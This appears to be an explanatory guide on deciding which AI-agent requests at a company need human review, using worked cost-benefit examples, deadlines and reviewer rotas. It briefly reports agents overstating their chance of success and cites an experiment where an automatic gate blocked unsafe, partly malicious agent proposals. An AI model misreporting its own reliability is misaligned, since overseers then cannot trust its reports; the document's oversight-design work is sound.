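| Large payment | May it pay a supplier's £40,000 invoice before the bank's 4:30 cut-off? |
| Refunds | May it pay fifty customers £200 each by 5:00 tomorrow? |
| Supplier quote | May it accept a price £900 below the next best, before 2:30? |
| Database change | May it delete an apparently unused column from the live customer database at 6:00? |
| Preference | Should the sales report due at 5:00 group sales by region or by product? |
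| Possible data leak | A link to a file of customers' addresses may be open to anyone. What now? |
| Courier address | Which address should a courier use for the Bristol warehouse? |
| Test files | May it delete 300 temporary test files? |

### What software can settle first

Two of the requests don't need a reviewer. The agent can look up the Bristol address in the company's records. A written rule lets agents delete files from the test folder, and an automated check confirms that all 300 files are in it.

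Automated checks also narrow the other questions. Software can confirm that the £40,000 invoice matches an order and that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, but it can't check whether the furniture arrived undamaged or whether someone will need the deleted column next month.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends a similar division of labor. In its experiment, an automatic gate cut the unsafe effects of agents' actions by roughly 40 percentage points without any human input. The paper suggests sending people the cases that the gate can't decide and stating what evidence is missing. The payment request should therefore include "no delivery note on file," not just "please approve." An ordinary company may not see the same improvement, because half the proposals in the experiment were malicious.

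A rule can limit a possible leak, but the engineer still has to investigate it. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the link is exposing data, at a loss of £100 a minute. Because the expected loss is £40 a minute, the company lets its security agent close suspicious links at once. Closing this one costs £2 a minute, because warehouse staff need the file. There is also a 10 percent chance that the same mistake has exposed other files, which adds an expected loss of £10 a minute. With the link closed, the company still loses an expected £12 a minute until the engineer investigates.

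### Who can answer, and by when

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises companies to name the person or role that owns each decision, since otherwise no one has the final say on an escalated request. Here the finance manager owns decisions about the payment and the refunds, the operations manager owns those about the quote and the report, and the engineer owns those about the database and the leak. Each passes the four tests for reviewing those requests.

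The time to spare is what remains after everyone has done their part:

$$\text{time to spare} = \text{time until expiry} - \text{response} - \text{review} - \text{action}$$

The quote expires in 90 minutes. The operations manager needs 15 minutes to respond and 10 to review it, and the agent needs 10 to place the order, leaving 55 minutes to spare. The payment has 210 − 60 − 15 − 5 = 130 minutes to spare even if it waits for the finance manager's meeting to end. An answer at 1:05 would be worth no more than one at 2:15, so the £40,000 at stake is not a reason to interrupt the meeting.

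### Whether a review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile when

$$p \times r \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $r$ the chance that the reviewer catches the error, $L$ the loss avoided by catching it, and $c$ the cost of the reviewer's attention. Suppose attention costs £1 a minute and recovering from an interruption takes 5 extra minutes. The payment has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and the finance manager catches half of these errors. Reviewing it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × £40,000 = £400 and costs at most £20.

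Reviewing a £200 refund with the same chances gains only £2. That is worth the £1 a minute's review costs in a batch, but not the £6 it costs as an interruption.

In some cases, the agent does nothing if no one answers, as when the quote lapses. The "action" in the test is then doing nothing, and $p$ is the chance that doing nothing is wrong.

| Without a review | Chance it is wrong | Chance the reviewer corrects it | Loss avoided | Gain | Cost if reviewed alone |
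|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent makes the payment | 2% | 50% | £40,000 | £400 | £20 |
| Agent pays one refund | 2% | 50% | £200 | £2 | £6 |
| Quote lapses | 80% | 90% | £900 | £648 | £15 |
| Agent deletes the column | 3% | 60% | £30,000 | £540 | £35 |
| Agent guesses the report layout | 40% | 100% | £10 | £4 | £6 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead recommends human approval for every irreversible action, including purchases. That rule is easier to apply, but it would have someone review a £3 purchase for a gain of 3 pence. The test used here doesn't override laws that require meaningful human involvement in some decisions about people.

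The test also leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version that can include them. If $q$ is the chance that the action is right and $r_H$ the chance that it is wrong after review, a review is worthwhile when

$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}$$

For a refund in the batch, $q$ is 0.98, $r_H$ is 0.01 and $c/L$ is 0.005. The right side is 0.985, so the review is worthwhile. But if the finance manager also wrongly changed 1 percent of the correct refunds, with the same loss from each error, $r_H$ would rise to about 0.02 and the right side would fall to about 0.975. Reviewing the batch would then no longer be worthwhile.

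When a reviewer can't check every request, the chance that a review will lead to a correction matters. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) made half of 720 answers wrong, then compared two ways of choosing 144 to review. One ranked answers only by the estimated chance of error. The other also considered how easily someone could fix the error and how much it mattered. Both selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but about 102 of those selected by the second method were fixable, compared with 43 for the first.

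No people took part, and preset rules determined which errors counted as fixable. The second method also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many were hard to fix. This is less of a problem for approvals, since a manager can refuse a suspicious payment without knowing the correct amount.

### The finished table

All fifty refunds depend on whether the customer's reason fits the returns policy. The facts differ, so the finance manager checks each refund individually, all in one sitting. The review gains £100 in total and costs £55, including one interruption. The report question isn't worth a separate interruption, but the operations manager can answer it for £1 straight after the quote.

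| Request | Reviewer | Time to spare | Expected loss if nobody answers | Mode | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible data leak | Engineer | None | £12 a minute | Synchronous, now | Keep the link closed; call a contractor after 10 minutes |
| Supplier quote | Operations manager | 55 minutes | £720 | Synchronous | Let it lapse |
| Preference | Operations manager | Over 3 hours | £4 | Batch, after the quote | Group by region and say so in the report |
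| Large payment | Finance manager | 2 hours 10 minutes | £50 late fee | Queue, first at 2:00 | Hold until tomorrow |
| Refunds | Finance manager | 26 hours | £200 | Batch, after the payment | Pay at 4:50 tomorrow |
| Database change | Engineer | About 4 hours | Almost none | Queue, after the leak | Leave the column in place |
| Courier address | None | – | – | Settled by a record | – |
| Test files | None | – | – | Settled by a rule and a check | – |

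The fallback is to hold the payment but pay the refunds. Paying the £40,000 unchecked has an expected loss of £800. Holding it until tomorrow has an expected cost of £470: £50 for lateness, £20 for the review and £400 for errors that the manager misses. Paying all the refunds unchecked has an expected loss of £200, while holding them past the deadline would cost £500 if the company owes each customer a £10 voucher for a late refund.

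The payment comes before the refunds because it has more at stake and the finance manager will be fresher.

### When a reviewer leaves

Suppose the finance manager goes home ill at 1:30. The operations manager is the named deputy for payments and refunds, but catches only 30 percent of errors and needs 25 minutes to review the large payment. The operations manager's time is also scarcer now, so each minute costs £2. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a queueing model, in which a request must carry more risk to justify a review when reviewers are busier.

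| Request | Gain from the deputy's review | Cost | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment | £240 | £60 | The deputy reviews it this afternoon |
| Fifty refunds | £60 | £110 | Wait for the finance manager; pay at 4:50 tomorrow if still absent |

The other rows stay the same. The refunds lose their place today, although nothing about them has changed. If the company forwarded all the finance manager's requests to the deputy, it would use £110 worth of attention to save £60.

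Losing the engineer at 1:00 would matter more. The database change could wait, but the contractor would need 60 minutes to start on the leak and 20 to investigate it. If the company closed only the suspicious link, it would lose an expected £960 in that time. Closing every shared link would cost £8 a minute in lost work and £150 to restore the links, or £790 in all. With the engineer there, the investigation ends after 25 minutes, and closing only the suspicious link is cheaper, at £300 compared with £350. The best safe state therefore depends on who is on duty, so the company should change it when the rota changes.

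### Thirty requests from one fault

Now suppose everyone stays, but the service that checks delivery addresses fails at 2:20. Thirty agents each ask the operations manager whether to send a parcel without the check. The courier collects at 4:00, and each late parcel costs £5.

No single parcel justifies a £6 interruption, but all thirty together put £150 at risk, so the group deserves immediate attention. A system that classified each request separately would leave all thirty in the queue. Interrupting the operations manager for each one would take 180 minutes.

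The software should group the requests by their common cause, then separate those that need different answers:

| Group | Reviewer | Answer needed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failed service | Engineer | Repair it or switch to a backup | 10 minutes |
| 27 parcels to addresses used before | Operations manager | One answer for all 27 | 1 minute |
| 3 parcels to new addresses | Operations manager | One answer for each | 3 minutes |

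This takes 24 minutes in total, with one interruption for each person. If the engineer restores the service first, the agents can run their checks and withdraw the questions. If nobody answers by 3:50, the fallback is to send the 27 parcels and hold the other three.

The software should then sort the whole list again, because a new request can change the best order of those already waiting, as Wang and colleagues showed with three tasks.

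### When an estimate is wrong

Reviewing the payment would still be right even if the estimates had large errors, because the gain is 20 times the cost. For a refund in the batch, the gain is only twice the cost. If the finance manager catches errors at the 13.6 percent rate of the testers in Anthropic's study, reviewing the payment still gains about £109, but reviewing a refund gains only 54 pence. That is less than the review costs, so the refunds should then go out without one. The company should focus on improving its estimates for requests where the gain is close to the cost.

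A poor catch rate can require more reviews rather than fewer. *READY or Not* (2026) examines companies that must reach a fixed level of reliability. When it lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 percent, the average share of cases sent to people rose by 23 points, to 76 percent, because more reviews were needed to reach the same target. Before responding to a poor catch rate, a company should therefore decide whether it wants the lowest total loss or a guaranteed error rate.

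Misreading a time zone can also change a request's class. If the supplier's 2:30 deadline is in a time zone an hour ahead, the quote expires at 1:30 British time and has −5 minutes to spare, so the system should alert a deputy as well.

The chance of error should not come from the agent alone. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports one case in which agents predicted success in 77 percent of tasks but succeeded in 22 percent. If an agent estimated the refund error rate at 0.5 percent when it was really 2 percent, the estimated gain would fall from £2 to 50 pence and the company would wrongly skip the batch.

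Past results are a better source, but only if there are many of them. Reviewing the £40,000 payment stops being worthwhile only if fewer than 0.1 percent of such payments are wrong. Lonkar calculates that a company would need about 2,995 independent cases without an error to be 95 percent confident of that. A year without a bad payment is weak evidence if the company made only 60 payments.

### Who should set the classes

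When requesters choose the class of their own requests, the top class can fill up. Doctors at the University of Chicago could order CT scans as either "stat," meaning an emergency, or routine. Cui, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *4192 Decreasing Inappropriate STAT Image Ordering*, found that the doctors had marked 1,710 of 3,345 orders, or 51 percent, as stat. In an initial check of 227 stat orders, only 6 percent were judged inappropriate, but the check relied on the reasons the ordering doctors had written, so it could have missed exaggeration. Even justified labels do little to show which scans should come first when half of them are marked stat.

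Language models rate severity both too high and too low. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) had eight models rate the severity of reported security flaws. None recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports, and seven of the eight put too many reports in the "high" class. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), two models trained for the task missed 31 and 64 percent of the critical reports. Most of the misses were only one level too low. If people read every report the weaker model rated "major" or above, they would catch 95 percent of the critical reports, but they would have to read about 74 percent of all reports in the original mix.

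Urgency seems especially hard to judge from a request's wording. *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets* (2025) reports that a model scored 87 percent on impact but only 70 percent on urgency, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false positives. The paper describes the urgency labels as noisier and more subjective. An expiry time and a recorded default are more reliable than a phrase such as "as soon as possible."

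The people accountable for the losses should therefore set the classes in advance, and software outside the agents should apply them. At the furniture company, the finance manager sets the rules for payments and the engineer sets those for databases. The software then assigns each request a class based on the amount, the system affected, the expiry and the default.

An agent may still know something that the rules don't cover, so it should be able to raise a request's class but not lower it. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes software that applies this restriction when sorting patients' cases. Fixed rules can force a case into the critical class, and the database rejects any record in which the rules have lowered a case's urgency. Cases that the model can't classify go below critical ones but above urgent ones. This is sensible when there are few such cases, but if a third of a company's requests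 couldn't be classified, they would delay the urgent requests.

The right to raise a request's class needs a limit, or every request could end up at the top. On Apple's devices, a critical notification sounds even when the user has muted the device, and an app can send one only with an approved entitlement. A company could similarly let its security agent, but not its reporting agent, use the top class. It should review that permission if the engineer keeps finding that the alerts could have waited.

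### Measures to keep

The company should count the requests that lapse unanswered and record the loss from each. It should separate the requests it chose to let lapse from those nobody saw, because letting ten discounts expire may be good triage, but missing one leak alert is a failure.

Each class of request needs its own response-time figure, and the share of answers that arrive in time is a better measure than the average. If reviewers answer nine quotes in 5 minutes each and the tenth in three hours, the average is 22.5 minutes, which looks safe for quotes with an hour left even though the tenth answer came too late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends recording how long reviewers take to obtain the evidence and how often they approve without opening it. An answer may be slow because the reviewer lacks a login, not because they are busy.

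The next number to check is how many decisions the reviews change. If 2 percent of refunds are wrong and the finance manager catches half, 1,000 reviews should change about 10. If they change none, either the agent makes fewer errors than expected or the manager is missing them. If they change 50, someone should check a sample for correct decisions that the manager wrongly changed, which Lonkar counts as a separate failure.

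Known test cases can help show whether a good review record comes from a careful reviewer or from an agent that rarely errs. The company adds a few requests it knows are wrong, some late in a long sitting, and makes sure that approving them has no effect. A reviewer who catches all 10 planted errors could still be missing up to 26 percent of such errors, at 95 percent confidence, and one who catches all 30 could be missing up to 10 percent.

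The company then replaces the guessed catch rate in the test with the measured one. If the finance manager catches 3 of 20 planted refund errors, the rate is 15 percent, and reviewing a refund gains only 60 pence for every £1 of attention. The company should then improve the screen, shorten the sitting or stop reviewing refunds.
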